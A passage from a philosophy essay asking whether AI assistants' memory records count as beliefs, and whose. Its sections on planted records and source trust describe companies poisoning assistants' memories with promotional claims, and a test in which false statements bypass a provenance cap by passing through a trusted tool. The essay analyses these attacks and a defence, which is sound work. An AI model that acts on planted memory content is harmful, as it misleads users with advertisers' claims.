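The distinction between belief and acceptance is hard to apply to a machine. According to Alston, someone who merely accepts a claim shares nearly all of a believer's dispositions, including those to reason from the claim and act on it. The main one missing is the tendency to feel that the claim is true. Most of the shared dispositions show up in behaviour, so researchers could look for them in an assistant, but nobody knows how to check whether an assistant feels that something is true. It is also unclear what would count as an assistant deciding to accept something.

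The role of context is easier to test. Suppose a manager asks the airline's assistant why so many passengers pay extra for their bags at the gate. An assistant that believes its note will rule out the obvious explanation that passengers haven't read the rules. If it offers that explanation but still doesn't recite the rules to passengers, it is treating the note the way the lawyer treats her client's innocence.

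Using a record in only some contexts isn't enough for it to count as accepted, though. Suppose an assistant remembers the user's diet when recommending a restaurant but books a lunch of sausages in Lyon because its search missed the record. It hasn't adopted a premise for restaurants only. Soter notes that philosophers who think a person's beliefs are fragmented don't think the resulting variation is voluntary. For a record to count as accepted, the limits on its use should depend on what the premise is for, as they do in the airline's case.

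Soter also proposes that someone who accepts a claim holds back a belief, keeping it from affecting their reasoning and action as it usually would. The lawyer does this with her belief in her client's guilt. This could fit the airline's assistant, since a model has presumably learned in training that few people read baggage rules. It doesn't fit "The user is vegetarian", because the model has no earlier belief about this user's diet to hold back. If an assistant uses that record wherever food comes up, there is little reason to say that the assistant merely accepts it.

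A sceptic also can't easily say that assistants accept their records without having any beliefs. *Believing, Accepting, and Holding True* argues that acceptance, though distinct from belief, rests on it. The lawyer's policy makes sense only because she believes things about the trial, such as that the jury is listening. If an assistant has no beliefs at all, it probably can't have a policy of using something as a premise either, in which case "acceptance" is as generous a description as "belief".

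### Notes from another agent

Agents increasingly read what other agents have written. The systems that Ding and colleagues survey include groups of agents that share a workspace and customer-support agents that carry one case across many sessions and operators. Suppose one agent writes "The customer has returned the faulty kettle". The next day another agent reads the note and, with no other evidence about the kettle, sends a refund.

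A nurse coming on shift is in much the same position. The nurse reads in a colleague's note on the chart that the patient has already had a painkiller, and normally believes it. If the second agent, unlike the nurse, treats the note only as a claim, it should sometimes check notes or give more weight to some authors than to others. Ding and colleagues observe that the origin and authority of stored records "were fixed in the past and are rarely re-examined". They mean this as a safety warning, but it is also some evidence of endorsement, since an agent that never considers where its records came from treats them much as Otto treats his notebook.

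If the two agents run on the same model and share a store, one could say instead that the second agent remembers the kettle. Whether it is remembering or relying on what the first agent reported depends on whether the two agents are one believer, but either way it uses the record to handle the refund.

### Planted records

Clark and Chalmers left open whether Otto believes what somebody else has slipped into his notebook. Companies have since tried something similar with AI assistants. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that its security researchers had found 50 distinct attempts over 60 days to make assistants remember promotional claims, most often that a company was a trusted or authoritative source. The attempts came from 31 real companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one involved a security vendor. The researchers counted attempts, and Microsoft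 says their success varied between assistants and over time.

Suppose one attempt worked, and an assistant's store now contains "Brightwell is a trusted source on nutrition", where Brightwell is an invented vitamin seller. The model receives this record whenever the user asks about food supplements, treats it as true, and cites Brightwell. The first three features of Otto's case are present. The fourth, that someone consciously endorsed the information in the past and stored it for that reason, seems to be missing, because the user has never seen the sentence and Brightwell wrote it as an advertisement.

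Anyone who requires past endorsement can therefore say that the assistant doesn't believe the sentence. This works well for planted records, but taken literally, the requirement demands *conscious* endorsement, and nobody has shown that an AI system consciously endorses anything. Users' endorsement can't take its place, because they didn't ask for most of their records and may never have read them, so the literal requirement would exclude nearly everything in a typical store.

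We could weaken the requirement by leaving out consciousness and asking only that the system saved the sentence because it judged it to be true. "The user is vegetarian" would then qualify if a model inferred it from the remark about lentils. But if the user opened the file and typed "The user eats fish", that line would fail because no model had judged it. Brightwell's sentence might pass, if the advertisement persuaded the model that Brightwell was reliable and the model saved the sentence for that reason. So the weaker requirement would exclude some records that users wrote honestly and might admit some that were planted.

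It seems better to drop the requirement, as Clark and Chalmers suggest we might. People also pick up beliefs they never consciously endorsed. A man who has walked past the same poster for years may be convinced that one brand of battery lasts longest, without ever having thought about it. We would say he believes it on poor grounds, and that the advertiser is partly to blame. If the record about Brightwell guides the assistant's advice as its other records do, we can say the same of the assistant.

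According to Microsoft, an assistant treats planted material as the user's legitimate preferences. If so, it may believe that the *user* trusts Brightwell, rather than that Brightwell is reliable. A damning review of Brightwell's products would be evidence against the company's reliability but hardly against the user's trust in it. An assistant that believes only that the user trusts Brightwell might know the company's advice is poor and still cite it to please the user. As with the sunscreen record, a request on someone else's behalf would help show which belief the assistant has.

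### Trust in the source

Other people can access a notebook much more easily than a memory, and the philosopher Kim Sterelny has argued that this matters to the extended mind. Someone may have put information in a shared space to mislead us, so we need to be as wary of it as we are of other people's claims, whereas we can mostly trust what is in our own heads. If an assistant has to guard against its own store, the store starts to look less like part of its mind and more like an outside source it consults.

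However, this depends on when the guarding happens. People are usually most wary of a claim when they first hear it. Once they believe it, they don't question the speaker's motives each time they recall it. A memory store can work the same way if the system checks claims before saving them and relies on them afterwards.

Singh's memory system Nous does some of its checking at that stage, when it rates the reliability of each new statement. When Singh let the system judge reliability from wording alone, false statements in an authoritative style received an average of 0.96. The remedy was to cap the score by provenance, meaning where the statement came from:

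reliability = the lower of (trust in the source) and (confidence of the wording)

If a claim's reliability is capped at its source's trust level, a confident claim from a web page with a trust level of 0.2 gets a reliability of only 0.2. In a simulation, four trusted statements established a fact, and an attacker added between one and 50 false ones through a source with that trust level. The attack never succeeded against the capped system, but a single false statement was always enough against a system that judged reliability by wording. A system that followed the majority resisted three false statements but not ten.

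Repetition didn't help the attacker because Nous treats a statement with low enough reliability as evidence that the statement is false, as it did with the hedged remark about fish. With two candidate values, each repetition at a reliability of 0.2 multiplies the odds in favour of the other value by four (0.8 ÷ 0.2). After 50 advertisements, the system assigns a higher probability than before to the advertisements being false.

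The same rule makes the system more likely to reject true corrections. When correct information came from a source with a trust level of 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100 to 54 percent. Suppose a museum announces new opening hours on its website, which the system files under "web". Each time the system reads the new hours, it could become more confident in the old ones. A trust level that left the probabilities unchanged would be more appropriate for sources that are merely unknown.

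Singh assigned the trust levels by hand, and the cap failed completely when the false statements passed through a tool that the system trusted. To prevent this, the system would have to track the original source of information through every tool that handles it, which Singh leaves to future work. Recording sources would be useful even without the cap. If Brightwell's scheme were discovered, the system could find every record that came from the company and reconsider it. People often can't do this, because they remember a claim long after they've forgotten who made it.

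So a memory store can require vigilance and still hold beliefs. The need for vigilance counts most against a store whose records the agent has to verify before each use, as GitHub's Copilot does with its notes about code, and much less against one that filters what comes in. The filtered store's beliefs will still be only as reliable as the filter.

### The user as believer

The records could also be the user's beliefs. Clark and Chalmers suggest that a waiter at a favourite restaurant might store a diner's beliefs about the meals he likes best, and that a secretary, an accountant or a collaborator might hold other beliefs for someone. They say this depends on a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility, and many people now trust an AI assistant at least as much as they trust a waiter.

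"The user's bicycle takes 28-inch tyres" is a better example than "The user is vegetarian", because users may need an assistant to remember their tyre size but not their diet. The user saves the size so as not to have to remember it, then each spring asks the assistant for it and buys whatever size it gives. This user consciously endorsed the information, stored it on purpose, consults it whenever it is relevant and trusts the answer. All four features of Otto's case are present, more clearly for the user than for the assistant.

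Few records are like this. ChatGPT wrote most of the donated entries unasked, and a user who doesn't know that an entry exists can't be relying on it. If the waiter privately notes that a diner tips badly, the diner has not stored a belief with the waiter. Pan, Huang and Yang (2026), in *Memory as Asset*, argue that people should own and control the memories that AI systems keep about them, but legal ownership wouldn't make those records the user's beliefs, since a person can own a diary without believing what it says.

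*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes a different way for people to hand over some of their believing to AI. An interaction counts as belief offloading only if the person adopts a claim because of what the AI said, reasons with it or acts on it, and continues to be guided by it over time and in different situations. In one example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, tries the rather expensive shop it suggests, and becomes a regular. The belief is then in the newcomer's own head, and it would survive if the company deleted every record of the conversation. The tyre size doesn't meet the first condition, because the user only retrieves it through the assistant. Guingrich and colleagues would presumably class it as ordinary cognitive offloading, like saving passwords on a computer.

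They also hold that believing something means taking a stance for which one is answerable. In the case of the tyres, this supports attributing the belief to the user. If the user tells a friend the wrong size, the friend can reasonably complain to the user, while it is unclear what holding the assistant to account would involve. But answerability is a demanding requirement. Many people would say that a dog believes there is food in the cupboard, even though the dog doesn't have to justify itself to anyone.

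It seems that more than one party can rely on the same record. Two flatmates can both rely on a note on the fridge about which day the bins go out. Similarly, the user may ask the assistant for the tyre size, and the assistant may use the same record when ordering inner tubes.

Suppose the user buys a new bicycle with smaller tyres and doesn't tell the assistant. The user no longer believes that the bicycle takes 28-inch tyres, but the assistant goes on ordering the old size. The user's belief has ended while the assistant's continues, although the record hasn't changed. The record therefore can't be identical to both beliefs, since they would then be one belief and would have to end together. It can at most be part of each, with the user's reliance on it completing one belief and the assistant's reliance completing the other. This is easier to reconcile with the view that a belief is a disposition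 supported by the record than with the claim that the record by itself is the belief.

### Records of what the user believes

GPT-4o found information about the user's state of mind in 52 percent of the entries that Dash and colleagues collected. Of those entries, 73 percent concerned desires, 16 percent intentions, 14 percent emotions and 11 percent beliefs, with some entries in more than one category. Beliefs, which here included values and self-image, appeared in about 6 percent of all entries (0.52 × 0.11 ≈ 0.06).

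A record such as "The user thinks the museum closes at five" attributes a belief to someone other than the assistant. To use it properly, the assistant has to keep what the user believes separate from what is true.

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) found in *Belief in the Machine* that language models had particular trouble acknowledging a user's belief when it was false. Nguyen and Salim (2026) followed this up in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, testing ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They used 500 true statements and 500 false ones in prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. With "believe", the models were right 28 percentage points more often when X was true than when it was false.

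The gap depended on the wording. It rose to 50 points for "I vaguely remember", while for "I seriously doubt" the models did 14 points better when X was false. Among the five largest models, accuracy on false statements fell by 18 to 48 points when the user claimed to be 100 percent confident instead of 80 percent or less. The models seemed to be judging whether X was true instead of answering the question they were given. In a sample of their written reasoning, they mainly checked the facts in 43 percent of responses. When X was false, those responses were right 25 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the rest.

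To test whether fact-checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction to the prompts. For "believe" and three similar expressions, accuracy on false statements was 48 percent with no added instruction, 37 percent when the models were told to fact-check, and 81 percent when they were told not to. So the models can mostly report what a user believes, but they tend to correct the user instead. These tests used single prompts and did not store beliefs between sessions. Stored records may also be easier for models because they normally refer to "the user" instead of "I". Suzgun and colleagues found that 2024 models correctly answered 81 percent of questions about other people's beliefs, but only 54 percent of those about the speaker's own.

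Assistants also make the opposite mistake. In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, models often deferred to opinions in the user's stored memories when the request called for an objective answer. Two questions would show whether an assistant avoids both errors. Suppose it has the record about the museum and can look up the real closing time, which is six. In one session the user asks, "What time did I think the museum closes?", and in another, "How late can my sister arrive?" The assistant should answer the first question with five o'clock and plan the sister's visit around six. If it answers six to the first question, it has replaced the user's belief with the fact. If it plans the visit around five, it may have adopted the user's mistake, and the belief that the museum closes at five would then be the assistant's as well as the user's.

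## Which entity holds the belief: model, conversation or assistant

If an assistant believes that the museum closes at five, what exactly is doing the believing? "The assistant" has so far been a name for whatever the user is talking to, and several things fit that description:

- **The model:** the trained network, with the same weights for every user.
- **The conversation:** the model at work on one exchange, from the first message to the last.
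- **The character:** the personality that appears in the exchange, such as the patient, helpful one that companies train their models to show.
- **The assistant in a narrower sense:** a model together with one user's memory store and the software that connects them.

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) call the choice among such candidates the individuation problem. They note that even someone who thinks mental states in language models are only a useful fiction faces this problem.

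The model is the easiest candidate to rule out, because a stored record such as "The user is vegetarian" affects replies to only one of its many users. A particular computer is no better a candidate, because one machine may process many conversations at once, and successive messages in one conversation may go to data centres in different states.

### Threads

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. By "virtual" he doesn't mean unreal. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats his comparison of such an entity to an Amazon shopping cart, which runs on computers around the world but is a single cart to the shopper.

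Chalmers uses the term "quasi-belief" to avoid deciding whether these entities have minds. A system has a quasi-belief if we can make sense of its behaviour by treating it as having the belief. Interpretationists say that believing is nothing more than this, whereas Chalmers is only defining a new term. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes a passage in which Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are "cheap", since even a Roomba vacuum cleaner with a map has them about the apartment. An assistant that keeps choosing meatless restaurants for a user clearly has a quasi-belief about the user's diet. We can therefore ask which entity holds it before settling whether it is a real belief.

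Some services change models in the middle of a conversation, for example by sending a hard question to a slower model. Chalmers thinks the user is still talking to the same thing afterwards. The definition of a *thread* allows for this, because a thread is a chain of successors that can involve different models. A model working on one step of the conversation is the successor of whatever handled the previous step if it receives the conversation so far as its context.

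By this definition, a thread normally ends when the conversation does. The June conversation doesn't continue the March thread, because the software gives the model a line about the user's diet, not the March transcript. If only threads have beliefs, the April conversation about tax forms could have had a standing belief about the diet, provided the record was in its context. But no belief about the diet would have existed on a day when the user didn't open the app.

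But Chalmers also describes the successor relation as roughly one of memory, and is sympathetic to the view that psychological links make someone the same person over time. Anyone who shares that sympathy has a reason to let a memory store link conversations too. The link would be weak, since a new conversation may get only a dozen lines from the store, while each step within a conversation gets everything said so far. Appealing to the link also risks circularity, because the record is a lasting belief only if the two conversations have one believer, and they have one believer partly because the belief lasts. We can avoid this by describing the link causally, since the remark about lentils led to the record and the record led to the menu, whoever the believer is.

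### A new reader for the same text

Beckmann and Butlin object to threads that cross from one model to another. As a model processes a text, it computes lists of numbers for each token and reuses them when processing later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, which is much smaller than the leading models, the prediction at the 101st token uses 64,000 links to earlier tokens (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 tokens), each carrying 128 numbers.

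These links carry some information that never appears in the text. Researchers gave a Claude model a line of verse ending in "grab it" and asked for a rhyming line. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and a representation of "rabbit" was active before it began the line. If another model had taken over after "His hunger", it would have received those two words but not that representation, and might have ended the line with "habit".

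When a different model takes over a conversation, it can't use the old model's stored numbers, so it reads the transcript from the beginning and computes its own. In Beckmann and Butlin's view, every mental state is then suddenly replaced for no rational reason, which they think strongly suggests that the conversation contains two minds, one after the other. When the same model moves to another server and rereads the transcript, the states are almost exactly the same as before.

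This objection also applies to memory when the model stays the same. In June the model starts from one sentence about the user's diet, so it doesn't rebuild the states it had in March. By Beckmann and Butlin's reasoning, the two conversations then belong to different minds. However, the content of the belief can still pass from March to June, because any capable model can read "The user is vegetarian" and represent roughly what it means. The plan to end on "rabbit", by contrast, would be lost because nobody had written it down.

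Congdon criticises threads for a different reason, which is that a system could in principle switch between models at every token and still write coherent text. Congdon concludes that threads exist only at the level of single tokens, if they exist at all. That conclusion seems premature, because coherent text is itself some evidence of a pattern that spans many tokens.

Congdon also doubts that a state is psychological if one prompt can reverse it, as when a user tells the assistant to act as a villain. This objection has less force for beliefs about the user, because the prompt could change the assistant's aims without changing its information. For example, an assistant acting as a villain might recommend a steakhouse out of spite to a user it knows is vegetarian, and it would have to use that belief to do so.

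### Characters and conversations

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that a lasting companion in a chat is an illusion, because ten messages may go to ten copies of a model in ten data centres. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that the character the user talks to is a pattern in the exchange between the user and whatever models contribute to it, and was never inside any of the models. Following Dennett, they count such a pattern as real if describing it lets someone predict the exchange more efficiently than they could from the physical details.

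Not every character passes this test. When Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen in a game of Dungeons and Dragons, Callum can predict the Queen's next move from the Queen's wishes. But Roberta's wishes predict it just as well, and they also explain what happens when she steps out of the role, so there is no need to attribute a separate mind to the Queen. Keeling and Street think a chatbot's character has no Roberta behind it, because several models may produce its words and none of them has a unified psychology apart from the character. They also distinguish the chatbot's character from Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two castaways would have no reason to agree about what Wilson thinks, because a ball never does anything to prove either of them wrong, whereas a chatbot's replies can prove its users wrong about what it thinks.

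On this view a character can survive a change of model. The Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride* is a series of men who take over the same role, and the role continues as long as each can play it. But an experiment by Beckmann and Butlin suggests that a character depends on how the model has processed the conversation as well as on its text. They took a conversation in which a small model had come to present itself as a conscious being, left the transcript unchanged, and altered only the numbers the model had stored while processing its own earlier replies. When they asked "Who are you?" ten times, the unaltered version answered "ghost in the machine" every time and the altered version answered "language model" every time. The result is preliminary and comes from one model, and nobody edits these numbers in ordinary use.

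Keeling and Street's view is also less helpful for the time between conversations. They hold that a character that has never appeared in a conversation is only a potential mind, so they could perhaps treat one that has appeared before as dormant. But if that character is also only a potential mind between conversations, it has no standing beliefs during that time.

In a comment on a blog post by pauldfr, Goldstein attributes beliefs and desires to individual agents "roughly individuated by the conversation". He compares beliefs to tectonic plates, which exist because they are part of the best theory of geology. He suspects that much talk about personas comes from trying to find one set of beliefs for a whole model. *Tools, agents and sycophantic things* also treats each conversation separately, but only as a practical way to predict what the system will do.

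Counting each conversation as a separate agent makes sense when nothing passes between them, but less so once there is a memory store. An observer who knows what the user said in March can use it to predict the menu the assistant suggests in June, but couldn't if they treated the June conversation as a new agent. If beliefs belong to whatever unit gives the best explanation, that unit is probably the assistant with its store. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take a similar approach to the simulated town. They treat John Lin as one agent with one memory stream, even though he talks to his wife and his neighbours in separate exchanges.

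### Does a store give an agent a stable identity?

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, doubt that a memory store can make a system the same agent over time. They distinguish continuity, which is remaining the same agent during one run, from persistence, which is remaining the same agent across runs. They argue that external memory doesn't remove a language model's randomness or its sensitivity to small changes in wording, because the model never changes and memory is "just another form of context". An agent can still contradict an earlier decision when that decision is in its context.

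Agents can do this more or less often, and Perrier and Bennett themselves recommend measuring how often. People contradict themselves too, and an agent that picks a different meatless restaurant each time still consistently understands the user's diet. So random variation is a problem for persistence only if it affects what the agent takes to be true.

Perrier and Bennett's point about shared memory is harder to answer, because better models wouldn't remove the difficulty. They think it is unclear how many agents there are when two agents run on the same model with partly overlapping stores, or when one agent exchanges its store for another mid-task. That seems right, but it may still be clear that something believes a given record, even if it is unclear how many believers there are. If two agents share a project's notes and each also has a private file, the shared line about the database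 guides what both do, however we count them.

*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) suggests that a longer life and a persistent memory might narrow the gap between playing the part of something with desires and a self and actually being one.

### Four cases

Which entity holds the belief matters when the model and the store are separated. The table uses "character" in Keeling and Street's sense.

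| Case | Model | Conversation | Character | Assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company replaces the model and keeps the store | The old model's belief ends | Each new chat forms its own belief, as before | The belief continues if the new model can play the part | The belief continues if the new model uses the record much as the old one did |
| Many agents read one notes file at once | One believer | One believer for each session | One believer for each session | One believer, as long as they share the file |
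| Someone edits two copies of a store differently | One believer that contradicts itself | Separate believers that disagree | Separate believers that disagree | One believer has become two |
| The user opens a chat with memory off | No change | This chat lacks the belief | This character lacks the belief | The belief remains, but this chat can't reach it |

Suppose ten coding agents start work after reading the same note, "The test suite needs a local database". One of them then discovers that this is no longer true but hasn't yet changed the file. If all ten are a single believer, it is hard to say what that believer thinks at that moment. It is easier to say that one agent has changed its mind and nine haven't. Once the agent corrects the file and the others reread it, they all agree, and so will tomorrow's agents. The conversation therefore seems to be the better candidate for holding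 beliefs during a session, and the assistant for holding those that last between sessions. This division is odd, since in people a single mind does both. Beckmann and Butlin expect minds in language models, if there are any, to differ profoundly from ours, and allow that there may be no single, clearly correct way to count them.

Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the possibility that all ten agents are one mind, made up of the mechanisms in a model that produce a certain personality, wherever the model is running. They compare it to the television series *Pantheon*, in which a company runs many copies of an uploaded engineer at once and wipes their memories every day, yet all the copies are recognisably the same man. They find it no stranger for two copies to hold contradictory beliefs than for a person to believe different things at different times. The view fits lasting traits such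 as patience better than it fits a belief about the database, which the mind would hold only in the branches that had read the note.

Suppose a developer copies a project along with its notes, then changes one copy to say that the tests run without a database. We gain nothing by attributing a contradiction to the model, because the agents working on each copy behave consistently. It is less clear when one assistant becomes two. A second believer appears, if at all, when an agent starts to work from the second copy. If copying the file were enough, every nightly backup would create another believer, even though no model reads it.

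The user opens a chat with memory off and asks where to eat, and the reply recommends a steakhouse. It seems best to say that the user is talking to the model without the rest of the assistant. Chalmers discusses a similar case, the television series *Severance*, whose characters remember their working lives only at work and their private lives only outside it. Someone who thinks memory makes the person will say that two people share each body. One could instead say that the assistant believes the user is vegetarian but can't recall it, like Inga when she is asleep. But Inga needs only to wake up, while this chat will never get the record however long it goes on. If a second chat with memory on is open in another window, the assistant still has its belief there.

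### What has to last when the model changes

Replacing the model is the most common of the four cases, because companies do it several times a year and users generally keep talking to what they regard as the same assistant. Users can also take their memories to another company. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes a tool that Google launched in March 2026 for importing memories from other assistants into Gemini. The user copies a prompt into the old assistant and pastes its answer into Gemini. In Google's demonstration, the answer is a "User Onboarding Memory Log", described in its own text as "a durable synthesis" of one person's stored memories. Gemini therefore receives a new text based on the original records, which stay with the old assistant.

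This needn't end the beliefs. If the old store had the line "The user is vegetarian" and the log has "Doesn't eat meat or fish", Gemini may still treat the user just as the old assistant did. A belief can also change while the text stays the same. Suppose the old model takes "vegetarian" to rule out fish, but its replacement doesn't and suggests grilled salmon. The record is identical, but the new assistant lacks the old one's belief that the user doesn't eat fish.

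For a belief to persist, then, something must keep reading the record and using it in much the same way. The use need not match exactly, because one model's replies vary from day to day, and people's use of their beliefs varies too. But the new model should rely on the record for broadly the same purposes, draw broadly the same conclusions from it, and be ready to give it up for similar reasons.

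Experiments that gave several models the same information suggest that a new model may not use an unchanged store as the old one did. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, GPT-5.2 more often failed to use memories it needed, while irrelevant memories more often distorted Claude Opus 4.5's replies. A user who moved from GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.5 with the same store would probably find that the new assistant used the records more often, including where they didn't belong. In tests by Feng and colleagues, models that read the same history also differed widely in how often they acted on what they could recall. Neither study followed one user's store through an upgrade, and overall rates can hide differences in how models use particular records.

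One could test a transfer by running the removal test on both models. Suppose the record again raises the old model's rate of meatless recommendations from 30 to 95 percent. If it does the same for the new model, the belief seems to have survived, at least for restaurants. If the new model's rate is only 30 percent even with the record, the sentence has survived without the belief. A rise from 90 to 95 percent would be hard to interpret, because the new model would recommend meatless menus to nearly everyone even without the record.

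The new model might also do better than the old one. If it takes the diet into account when planning the weekend in Lyon, whereas the old model booked a lunch of sausages, its behaviour has changed considerably. But we wouldn't say it had lost the old belief, just as we wouldn't say that of a friend who had become more thoughtful about where to take us for lunch.
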